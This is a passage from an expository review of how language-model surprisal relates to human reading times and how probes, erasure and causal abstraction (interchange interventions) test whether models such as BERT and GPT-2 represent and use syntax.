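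The slowdown was 2 to 4 ms per bit, so a word with 10 bits of surprisal takes 20 to 40 ms longer to read than a fully predictable one. Δ was between 0.012 and 0.040. These effects are small but consistent across very different languages. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve did not significantly improve the fit in any language.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) extends the finding to Chinese. Surprisal improved the fit for every model size, corpus and reading measure at all 40 training stages tested.

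Some researchers still doubt that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Brothers and Kuperberg argued in 2021 that it depends on a word's probability itself rather than the logarithm. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 would then shorten reading time ten times as much as raising it from 0.05 to 0.1. Other researchers have found that each additional bit of surprisal slows reading more when surprisal is already high. Shain and colleagues found support for the logarithmic relationship in a large 2024 analysis, in which model surprisal also predicted reading times better than cloze probability did.

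Expectations may affect reading in ways that surprisal doesn't capture. Wilcox and colleagues also calculated contextual entropy, the surprisal a reader should expect on average before seeing the next word. Adding it to the regression improved the mGPT results in 8 of the 11 languages, but the improvement was significant in only 3. Readers may therefore slow down slightly in advance when they can't tell what is coming.

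### Larger models fit worse

Early studies found that the better a model was at predicting text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Oh and Schuler then found the opposite among larger transformers in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022). The best fits come from models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

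Larger models usually also have more training data, so either size or data could be responsible. Oh (2023) varied the two systematically in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. Most models of contemporary size fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then became less humanlike. Oh concludes that the massive amount of training data is mainly responsible. Two billion words is already about two lifetimes of language at 11 million words a year, the rate Wilcox and colleagues assume.

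One proposed cause is that heavily trained models predict rare words too well. After "the Treaty of", for example, a model trained on much of the web may give "Tordesillas" a fairly high probability, while many readers would have to pause on it. Another is that a transformer has exact access to earlier words that a person has half forgotten. In line with this, neural models with restricted access to earlier words have predicted English and Japanese reading times better than unrestricted ones. Models that behave like n-gram models may fit ordinary reading times best, according to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026).

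These explanations are compatible, because in both cases the model has information the reader lacks. They also mean that fit to reading times is a poor measure of grammatical ability. N-gram models do badly on many of the grammar tests in the previous section, and larger models tend to do better.

### Surprisal from earlier layers

Researchers can also use the logit lens, which applies a model's final step, the one that turns activations into probabilities, to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Kuribayashi and colleagues used this technique in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. They found that surprisal from earlier layers better predicted early reading measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while surprisal from later layers better predicted later measures.

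*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) finds that the depth at which a model resolves a word itself predicts how long people take to read it. This suggests that large models fit reading times poorly partly because researchers look only at the models' output.

Other properties of the activations help predict reading times. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how far each word pushes a model's hidden states off the path set by the preceding words. This measure was almost unrelated to surprisal (a correlation of 0.044). Compared with unsurprising words that continued the path, unsurprising words that disrupted it took about 0.8% longer to read, and surprising words that continued it took about 4% longer. Surprisal therefore misses an effect on reading time, though a fairly small one here.

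### Garden-path sentences

Ordinary texts are a weak test of surprisal theory because most of their sentences are easy. "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" is grammatical, but most readers stumble over it. After "The girl", a reader expects a verb, and "fed" seems to be that verb, though it could also begin a description of the girl, as in "the girl who was fed". "The lamb" fits the first interpretation well, since girls do feed lambs. In the second, the lamb is a dish that somebody served her. The next word, "remained", is a second verb without a subject of its own, which the first interpretation can't account for. "Fed the lamb" must therefore describe the girl, and she remained calm.

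*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people for sentences like this. Each sentence had a control that prevents the wrong analysis from the start, here "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". The two versions share "remained" and the words after it, so any difference in reading time on these words can't be due to their length or frequency.

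The participants also read 40 ordinary sentences, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate how much time surprisal costs. For GPT-2, one unit of surprisal added about 1.1 ms on the word itself and another 1.1 ms on the next word. Surprisal theory says that the same rate should apply to garden-path sentences. The slowdown was usually largest on the word after "remained", and the table shows how much of it GPT-2 predicts there:

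| Garden-path sentence | Control | Human slowdown | Share that GPT-2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained... | The girl who was fed the lamb... | 202 ms | 7% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained... | When the girl attacked, the lamb... | 150 ms | 15% |
| The girl found the lamb remained... | The girl found that the lamb... | 64 ms | 19% |

The percentages come from *An Existence Proof*, which uses the same data with slightly different exclusions. The predicted slowdown is far too small. At 1.1 ms per unit, the surprisal of "remained" would have to be about 180 units higher than in the control sentence to slow readers by 202 ms on the next word. GPT-2 also gets the order wrong, predicting the largest slowdown for the sentence with "attacked".

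The experiment also included plain agreement errors, such as "the doctors stops working". These slowed readers by 57 ms, much less than "The girl fed the lamb remained" did. One would expect this if most of the garden-path delay comes from working out a new structure, because an agreement error has no correct structure to find. Garden-path sentences do have one, but readers often failed to find it. They answered questions like "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44% of the time.

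Huang and colleagues conclude that predicting the next word is probably not enough to explain how people process syntax. Psycholinguists have long proposed a separate process of reanalysis, in which readers notice that they have misread the sentence and work out its structure again. But surprisal theory could still be right if GPT-2 is a poor model of human prediction and people find "remained" far less probable than it does.

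*An Existence Proof* pursues the second possibility by training GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences, then testing it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. After this training, the smallest GPT-2 model predicted 73% to 83% of the human slowdown. It also predicted reading times for ordinary texts better than before, even though it became worse at predicting one of the texts itself, with average surprisal rising by about 0.6 bits per token.

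This shows that some probability distribution can account for most of the slowdown. But surprisal theory doesn't define which distributions count as human expectation. If researchers are allowed to train the model on the reading times that the theory is supposed to explain, it's hard to imagine a result that would refute the theory. The same paper reports one limit on this flexibility. People slow down at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked", which many psycholinguists attribute to memory rather than prediction. Further training on such sentences reproduced at most 22% of that slowdown, and usually made the predictions for ordinary texts worse.

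### Reading on and looking back

Self-paced reading gives one reading time per word, which combines everything the reader does on that word. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these components by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read the same kinds of sentences. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models of different types, sizes and stages of training.

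Surprisal predicted reading times well when readers continued without looking back. In those cases, people spent 17 ms longer on the critical word in the three types of garden-path sentence than in the control sentences. GPT-2's surprisal predicted 12 ms, which is within the margin of error. The main exception was the word after "remained" in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained", where people took 33 ms longer and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 11 ms.

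Surprisal predicted far too small an effect when readers looked back. People were 92% more likely to look back from the critical word than in the controls, but the largest predicted increase was 8%. When they looked back from the following word, they took 584 ms longer than in the controls to get past it, but the largest predicted delay was 29 ms. Larger models with more training data predicted even smaller garden-path effects. Models with humanlike memory limits didn't solve the problem, nor did models that could track up to 1,000 analyses of a sentence at once.

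Using a different function to predict reading time from surprisal alone would not help either, because similar surprisals can go with very different reading times. Timkey and colleagues selected words with GPT-2 surprisals between 12 and 15 bits and measured how long readers who looked back took to get past the next word. These readers took an average of 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences.

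This is also a problem for the idea that GPT-2 is merely a bad stand-in. Its probabilities seem about right for readers who don't reread. If further training raised the surprisal of "remained" enough to account for the rereading, the higher value would predict far too long a delay for those readers. Reanalysis, or something like it, therefore looks like the better explanation for most of the slowdown.

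### Coherence illusions in Dutch

People also misremember what a text has told them. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mistakes in ten language models, using Dutch stories from earlier eye-tracking experiments. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" makes no sense here because she hasn't eaten an apple before. People still read such continuations faster than they do when both earlier fruits were pears, as if the apple Megan didn't eat had counted. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion.

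All ten models showed a similar pattern. The table gives the average surprisal of the phrase corresponding to "an apple" across 36 stories, for a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters (GEITje) and one with 125 million (GPT-Neo):

| Megan ate | She did not eat | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | 3.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| an apple | a pear | 4.7 bits | 7.1 bits |
| a pear | an apple | 8.5 bits | 8.1 bits |
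| a pear | a pear | 17.4 bits | 13.3 bits |

The illusion is the difference between the last two rows. "Again" is wrong in both, but mentioning an apple that Megan did not eat cuts GEITje's surprisal in half. For both models, surprisal also predicted how long people looked at this part of the sentence.

Language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the text, whatever its role there. This tendency alone could explain the difference between the last two rows, but not the difference between the middle two, since each of those stories mentions one earlier apple. GEITje's surprisal is almost 4 bits lower if Megan ate that apple, so the model evidently distinguishes the fruit she ate from the fruit she didn't.

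GPT-Neo barely makes this distinction. In a second experiment, where the distractor was something another person had eaten, GPT-Neo's surprisals for the two middle conditions were 9.4 and 9.5 bits, while GEITje's were 4.9 and 8.5. GPT-Neo's illusion may therefore come mostly from repetition. Yet Takmaz and colleagues got very similar results when they used either model to predict eye movements.

In a Dutch GPT-2 model, they also switched off 25 attention heads that behaved differently in the last two conditions. Surprisal stayed the same in the pear-and-pear stories and changed in the other three conditions. Takmaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads track what "again" refers to. But the pear-and-pear stories are the only ones without an earlier apple, so switching off heads that merely boost repeated words would produce the same result.

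### What a match or a mismatch can show

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that researchers should stop treating surprisals from different models as interchangeable. They compared GPT-2 with two models of similar size, Pythia and RoBERTa, on sentence fragments that people had completed in a cloze test. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. However, the logit lens showed that the probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia but jumped at the last layer in GPT-2. Many of Pythia's top guesses in early layers weren't words. For a fragment describing the ecosystem of Easter Island as "suffering from the effects of", its guesses at layer 2 were mostly strings of brackets.

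Some of this contrast probably comes from the method. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words, while Pythia uses separate sets. An early Pythia layer could therefore contain good information that becomes nonsense when decoded with the output vectors. Still, models that work differently inside can evidently produce very similar surprisals, as Levy's account allows.

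Surprisal can match human reading times even when the human data contain a serious error. More than 120 papers cite Natural Stories, a collection of English texts with self-paced reading times. In May 2025, its maintainers announced that the original release had misaligned the reading times with the words by one position. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask how surprisal could have been so successful on this corpus if it measures the effort at each word. Spillover is probably part of the answer, because many regressions include the surprisal of neighbouring words and so can still fit the data when it is shifted by one position. But if the comparison can succeed despite such an error, it isn't very sensitive to which word is causing the difficulty.

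How well a model's surprisal predicts people's reading of ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about the model's representations. Controlled sentences are more informative because they can separate explanations that are confounded in ordinary text, as in the two middle rows of the apple table.

Mismatches between surprisal and reading times also need careful interpretation. A large model may fit reading times badly because it has learned more names and facts than the reader, a difference unrelated to grammar. GPT-2's surprisal is higher at "remained" than in the control sentence, so the model is sensitive to the ambiguity even though its surprisal predicts only a small part of the delay. Up to that point, the model might represent both analyses of "fed", only one, or neither. To find out, researchers need to examine its activations and intervene on them.

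## Reading grammatical structure from a model's activations

Surprisal reduces everything a model has computed about a word's context to one number. The model's activations contain far more information, but they aren't labeled. The standard version of BERT represents each token with 768 numbers at each of 12 layers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the word is singular or plural. Researchers therefore train probes to find out.

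### Linear probes

The simplest probe is linear. To detect grammatical number, it multiplies each number in an activation **h** by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{plural} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here **θ** is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts **θ** and b using labelled words and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability of "plural".

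In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues trained such probes on BERT. Unsurprisingly, the probes identified the number of visible nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer, since the word itself usually shows its number. When a verb is replaced by a placeholder, the vector at that position starts with no information about number and acquires it over roughly the first seven layers, so the information must come from the rest of the sentence.

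Graichen and colleagues checked 147 studies that used probes to look for syntax, and 85% reported finding it, though journals may favour positive results. The signal is most often strongest in the middle layers.

### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looked for complete parse trees rather than a property of a single word, such as number. In a dependency parse, each word except the main one has a link to the word it depends on. "The author near the senators smiles" has five links: "the" to "author", "near" to "author", "senators" to "near", the second "the" to "senators", and "author" to "smiles". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path connecting them. "Author" and "smiles" are at distance 1, while "senators" and "smiles" are at distance 3, although they are next to each other in the sentence.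 The distances are enough to rebuild the tree, because words at distance 1 are linked.

The probe is a matrix B that projects each activation into a new space, usually a smaller one. The squared distance between two projected words is

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j) \rVert^2$$

Hewitt and Manning trained B on newspaper sentences with known parses, to make these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in the trees:

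$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{\text{tree}}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)^2 \right|$$

The sum runs over all sentences s and all pairs of words in each, and dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences from dominating. Squaring the distance makes a perfect match possible. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words three links apart are at squared distance 3.

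To recover a tree for a new sentence, one computes the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. A simple procedure is to link the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between them. Here are the six closest pairs in the example, with invented squared distances:

| Pair | Distance in the parse tree | Squared distance from the probe | Linked? |
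|---|---|---|---|
| the – senators | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| the – author | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| near – senators | 1 | 1.1 | yes |
| author – near | 1 | 1.3 | yes |
| senators – smiles | 3 | 1.7 | yes |
| author – smiles | 1 | 1.9 | no |

When the procedure reaches "author" and "smiles", they are already connected through "near" and "senators", so it doesn't link them directly. The recovered tree has four of the five correct links, which gives an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) of 80%. The missing link is the one that matters for agreement, so a fairly good score can hide an error that a linguist would care about.

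Hewitt and Manning got 82.5% from layer 15 of the larger version of BERT, and 77.0% from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 model built from LSTMs. Linking each word to the next one gives 48.9%. An LSTM layer with random weights on top of ELMo's input vectors gives 59.8%, which means that much of the structure must come from training on text. The structure also takes up relatively few dimensions. The activations have 768 or 1,024, but projecting them into more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

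In a companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt shows trees recovered from BERT for four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees contain mistakes, such as a link between "the" and a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together. This largely holds even when the verb has the wrong number, which suggests that the probe does more than pair words with matching endings.

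Attachment scores depend on the probe as well as the model. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had equally few parameters. The parser scored higher in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. A low score from the structural probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to do better still, but they wanted to test a strict claim about how the activations are arranged, and a powerful network could succeed even if that claim were false.

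### How much does the probe learn by itself?

If activations preserved only the identity of each word, a flexible enough probe could still learn from its training data that "senator" is a noun and "devour" is a verb. It would then score well on parts of speech even though the model represented nothing about them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Senator" might always have tag 12 and "devour" tag 31. Nothing in the language model's training could have produced these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer (an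 MLP) compare as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task but is far better at memorising arbitrary assignments. For syntactic links, the control task randomly assigns each word a rule that links it to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The large MLP scored 92.3% on real links and 93.0% on these arbitrary ones.

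Control tasks can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), and researchers had taken this to mean that it represents parts of speech better. But the second layer has higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0), so the first layer's lead in accuracy may only reflect that word identity is easier to read there.

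*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore does little to detect a probe that works out the grammar itself from the identities of neighbouring words. The random LSTM layer in Hewitt and Manning's experiment is a better check because it mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector. The structural probe recovered only 59.8% of the links from that layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which penalises a complicated probe directly.

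### Erasing the information

Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test whether it does, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased that information and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words.

They first train a linear probe, then remove from every activation the part that lies along the probe's direction:

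$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\theta} \rVert^2}\, \boldsymbol{\theta}$$

With **h** = (3, 4) and **θ** = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). The probe now predicts the same label for every word. Other directions usually still carry some of the information, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Since any damage to the activations might worsen the model's performance, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

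BERT's last layer normally gives the right word 94% of the time (the word itself is in the input). Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Erasing that information didn't lower the last layer's accuracy, so the final prediction step didn't need it. Erasing it from the middle layers did slightly hurt the prediction of hidden words, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier on.

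Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the erasure did. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that one can be high while the other is low.

Part-of-speech information seems to matter most for predicting a function word where one belongs. Erasing it cut BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

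For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, the experiment is much less convincing. INLP removed 738 directions out of 768. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions already lowered it to 12%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with gentler methods. Mean projection takes the average activation of the words with a given label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It does this once per label, so it removes only 41 directions for 41 dependency labels. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each kind of removal:

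| Erased property | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| Fine parts of speech | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

With INLP, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the low accuracies in those rows are not evidence that BERT uses the information. Mean projection lowered accuracy less, but the difference between targeted and random removal was much clearer. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. This evidence suggests that BERT uses dependency labels, though far less than the fall to 7% implied.

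Predicting words in general draws on many kinds of information at once, so Lasri and colleagues tested BERT on a task that requires grammatical number, which was predicting a hidden verb that must agree with its subject. Erasing number at the subject lowered accuracy only in layers up to the eighth, and erasing it at the verb's position lowered accuracy only after the ninth. This makes sense if number passes from subject to verb in the earlier layers. Before the transfer is complete, the verb's position can get the information again from the subject, and afterwards the subject's copy no longer matters.

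BERT also encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions at a subject or the noun directions at the verb did no harm, which is some evidence that the damage in the main experiment came from losing number rather than from the erasure itself. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together also read number almost perfectly, but erasing its directions at the verb's position had little effect on agreement. The probe was therefore using directions that BERT did not rely on at that position.

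Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to test how information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject, and by up to 40 when they blocked it from every word to the subject. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words.

Erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, and the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position. Later layers can also recover the erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. So if erasure leaves a model's behavior unchanged, the model may have recovered the information rather than done without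 it.

### Do models with better parse trees score higher on BLiMP?

If models rely on parse trees, one might expect those whose activations contain more accurate trees to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, RoBERTa and T5.

They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate the activations and scale each dimension, and a head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on. They used newspaper sentences to choose the best layer for the structural and head-word probes, and reused the structural probe's layer for the variant. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

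A correlation alone would be hard to interpret, because a model with generally better activations might do well on both probes and grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to syntax. It predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They used only pairs with the same part of speech, so that the control could not profit from that information. The regression is

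$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{syntax probe score} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{control probe score} + \varepsilon$$

They fitted it with and without the control term. Without it, the results over the whole of BLiMP were:

| Syntax probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating and stretching | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
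| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a 10-point higher attachment score would get about 1.3 points more on BLiMP. None of the slopes is significantly different from zero, and none of the probes explains more than about 5% of the variation between models. (Adjusted R² can be slightly negative because it includes a penalty for each predictor.)

Agarwal and colleagues then examined BLiMP's 13 phenomena separately. Only anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", had a significant relation with a syntax probe, and only for the first two probes. For subject-verb agreement, which ought to depend on syntax, all three slopes were slightly negative. The isolated correlation for anaphor agreement is poor evidence that syntax is responsible, because the control probe, which tests for word similarity, also significantly predicted a grammar score.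 Its adjusted R² for accuracy on irregular word forms was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the structural probe on anaphor agreement.

A whole-tree score might not show whether the probe found the link that matters, as in the example with "author" and "smiles", so the study also looked at single links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical edge is the link between "prints" and "aggravate". For two difficult agreement paradigms and two filler-gap paradigms, the study checked whether the structural probe found the critical edge and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for two unrelated coin flips.

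Finally, they compared each model's attachment scores for the pairs it got right with its scores for the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 paradigms had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that linear probing doesn't predict performance on these tests, and that the tests remain the gold standard for what a model knows about syntax. This is a good reason not to rank models by their probe scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses its parse information. If 32 models all chose the verb by finding the subject in an internal tree, their BLiMP scores could still differ because some have larger vocabularies, and their attachment scores could differ because some store the tree in a form that is easier for a linear probe to read, so the two scores might not be correlated at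 all. Conversely, a strong correlation would not have shown that the models use the trees.

The comparison could also have missed a moderate relation, because with 32 models and a correction for testing 13 phenomena, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. BLiMP scores are also an imperfect measure of what a model represents. Wang and colleagues' acceptability probe detected more grammatical information in activations than sentence probabilities showed.

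The result for critical edges is harder to explain away, because it compares a probe's output with the model's choice on the same sentence. But a model like GPT-2 assigns a probability to "aggravate" from the vector at "vase", before it has processed the verb, whereas the probe reads the link partly from the vector at "aggravate" itself. A model could therefore fail to identify the subject in time to predict the verb and still connect the two once it has processed both.

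Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, Lasri and colleagues intervened on the model, and their erasure experiments are good evidence that BERT uses number for agreement. But erasure can only show that a model does worse without the information, which could happen for many reasons. A more precise test is to change the subject's number instead of erasing it, perhaps along the direction that a probe has found, because the verb's number should then change to match.

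## How causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a model

Before changing the subject's number inside a network, a researcher has to say what should happen to the verb. In causal abstraction, this prediction comes from a small causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. For "The author near the senators is good", two variables are enough:

- N, the subject's number, is singular or plural depending on the subject noun.
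- V, the verb, is "is" if N is singular and "are" if N is plural.

Nothing else in the sentence affects V, so it shouldn't matter whether the sentence has "senator" or "senators", or whether the subject is an author or a pilot.

The hypothesis also has to say where the network keeps N, for example in the activation at "author" after layer 5. The test then takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the base input, "The author near the senators", and check that it prefers "is".
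2. Run it on the source input, "The authors near the senators", and save the activation at "authors" after layer 5.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the activation at "author" after layer 5 with the saved one. The remaining layers then compute the next word as usual.

This replacement is an interchange intervention. The matching intervention on the small causal model sets N to its value for the source sentence, plural, which changes V to "are". If the network also gives "are" a higher probability than "is", its output matches the small model's for this pair of sentences. If "is" still has the higher probability, the hypothesis about this location is wrong. The information may have moved to another position before layer 5, or the network may not use it at all.

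Agreement has only two possible outcomes, so an arithmetic example shows more clearly how much a swap can reveal. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping in the source's value at that location should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the result would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the whole total, 15. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 whatever order it adds in, so its ordinary behaviour can't distinguish these possibilities.

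An output of 12 also shows that the third number came from the base. A probe might be able to read the source's 6 from the replaced activation, but the network evidently doesn't use it there.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

An alignment map specifies which part of the network's state corresponds to each variable, and which activations count as which value. For a base *b*, a source *s* and a location *L* that the map assigns to N, the network *M* and the small causal model *C* agree if

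$$\tau\big(M_{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big) = C_{N \leftarrow s}(b)$$

The left side is the network's output on *b* when *L* has the activation it had on *s*. The right side is the small model's output on *b* when N has the value it had on *s*. The function τ translates the network's output into the small model's terms, here by picking the more probable of "is" and "are".

If this holds for every variable and every combination of inputs, the small model is an exact causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely manage that, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the two sides match:

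$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(M_{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big) = C_{N \leftarrow s}(b)\Big]$$

Here *P* is the set of tested pairs, and the bracket counts as 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise.

The choice of pairs affects the score. If a researcher draws singular and plural subjects at random, half the pairs have the same number in base and source. A swap with no effect on a network that always agrees correctly then gets an IIA of 50%. With only pairs that differ in number, the same useless swap gets 0%. (CausalGym uses only such pairs, and replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a log odds-ratio that measures how far the prediction moved.)

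*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory and breaks abstraction into three operations. The first ignores the parts of the network that the map leaves out, the second merges many numbers into a single variable, and the third merges many values into one. For agreement, the third operation means that the different activations at "author" and "pilot" must both count as "singular". To test this, a researcher should also use source sentences with other nouns, such as "The pilots near the senators".

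The theory includes an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo that explains why the choice of values matters. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Similarly, "because the subject is 'author'" is a poor explanation of why a model produced "is" if any singular noun would have had the same effect.

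### First experiments on inference

The method grew out of work on formal semantics, particularly on how negation reverses inferences. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". For *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts built 2,678 sentence pairs based on this reversal. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the second sentence entails the first.

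A BERT model trained on ordinary inference data was right on 94.4% of the sentence pairs without negation and 2.2% of those with it, as though "not" were absent. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it scored 90% on negated pairs with new words. BERT may have learned to reverse the relation when a pair is negated. The small causal model for this hypothesis has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words that differ (such as "plants" and "flowers"). The causal model outputs this relation, or its reverse if the sentences contain "not".

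Linear probes could decode the relation at 34 of the 36 locations examined, which is little evidence of where BERT uses it. The experimenters chose one promising location, the third layer at the changed word in the second sentence, and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap produced the predicted result. The largest group contained 98 examples. If swaps had random effects, even a group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely.

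Still, the 98 examples make up less than 4% of the dataset and contain only 13 of its 69 more specific words. The search was approximate and may have missed larger groups. BERT may also store the relation at different locations for different inputs. The result is good evidence that something like the reversal rule operates on some sentences, but weak evidence for a general rule.

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used harder sentences with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs, such as "Every baker eats no bread", which contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". Its small causal model computes the relation between the two object phrases, combines it with the relation between the verbs, and continues up the syntax tree to the whole sentence. BERT scored 88.5% on this task and an LSTM scored 46.3%.

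The researchers tested the nodes of the tree one at a time. At each location, they used a million ordered pairs drawn from 1,000 examples. For almost every node, they found a sizeable group of examples on which BERT behaved as the small model predicted, but the groups for the LSTM were much smaller. For the object phrases, the best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective.

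Probes again found the relation almost everywhere, even after a correction for selectivity, while swaps worked at only a few locations. This pattern is expected if much of what a probe can read doesn't affect the answer. But testing each node separately doesn't show that BERT computes the whole tree on any one sentence, because the nodes could work as predicted on different groups of examples.

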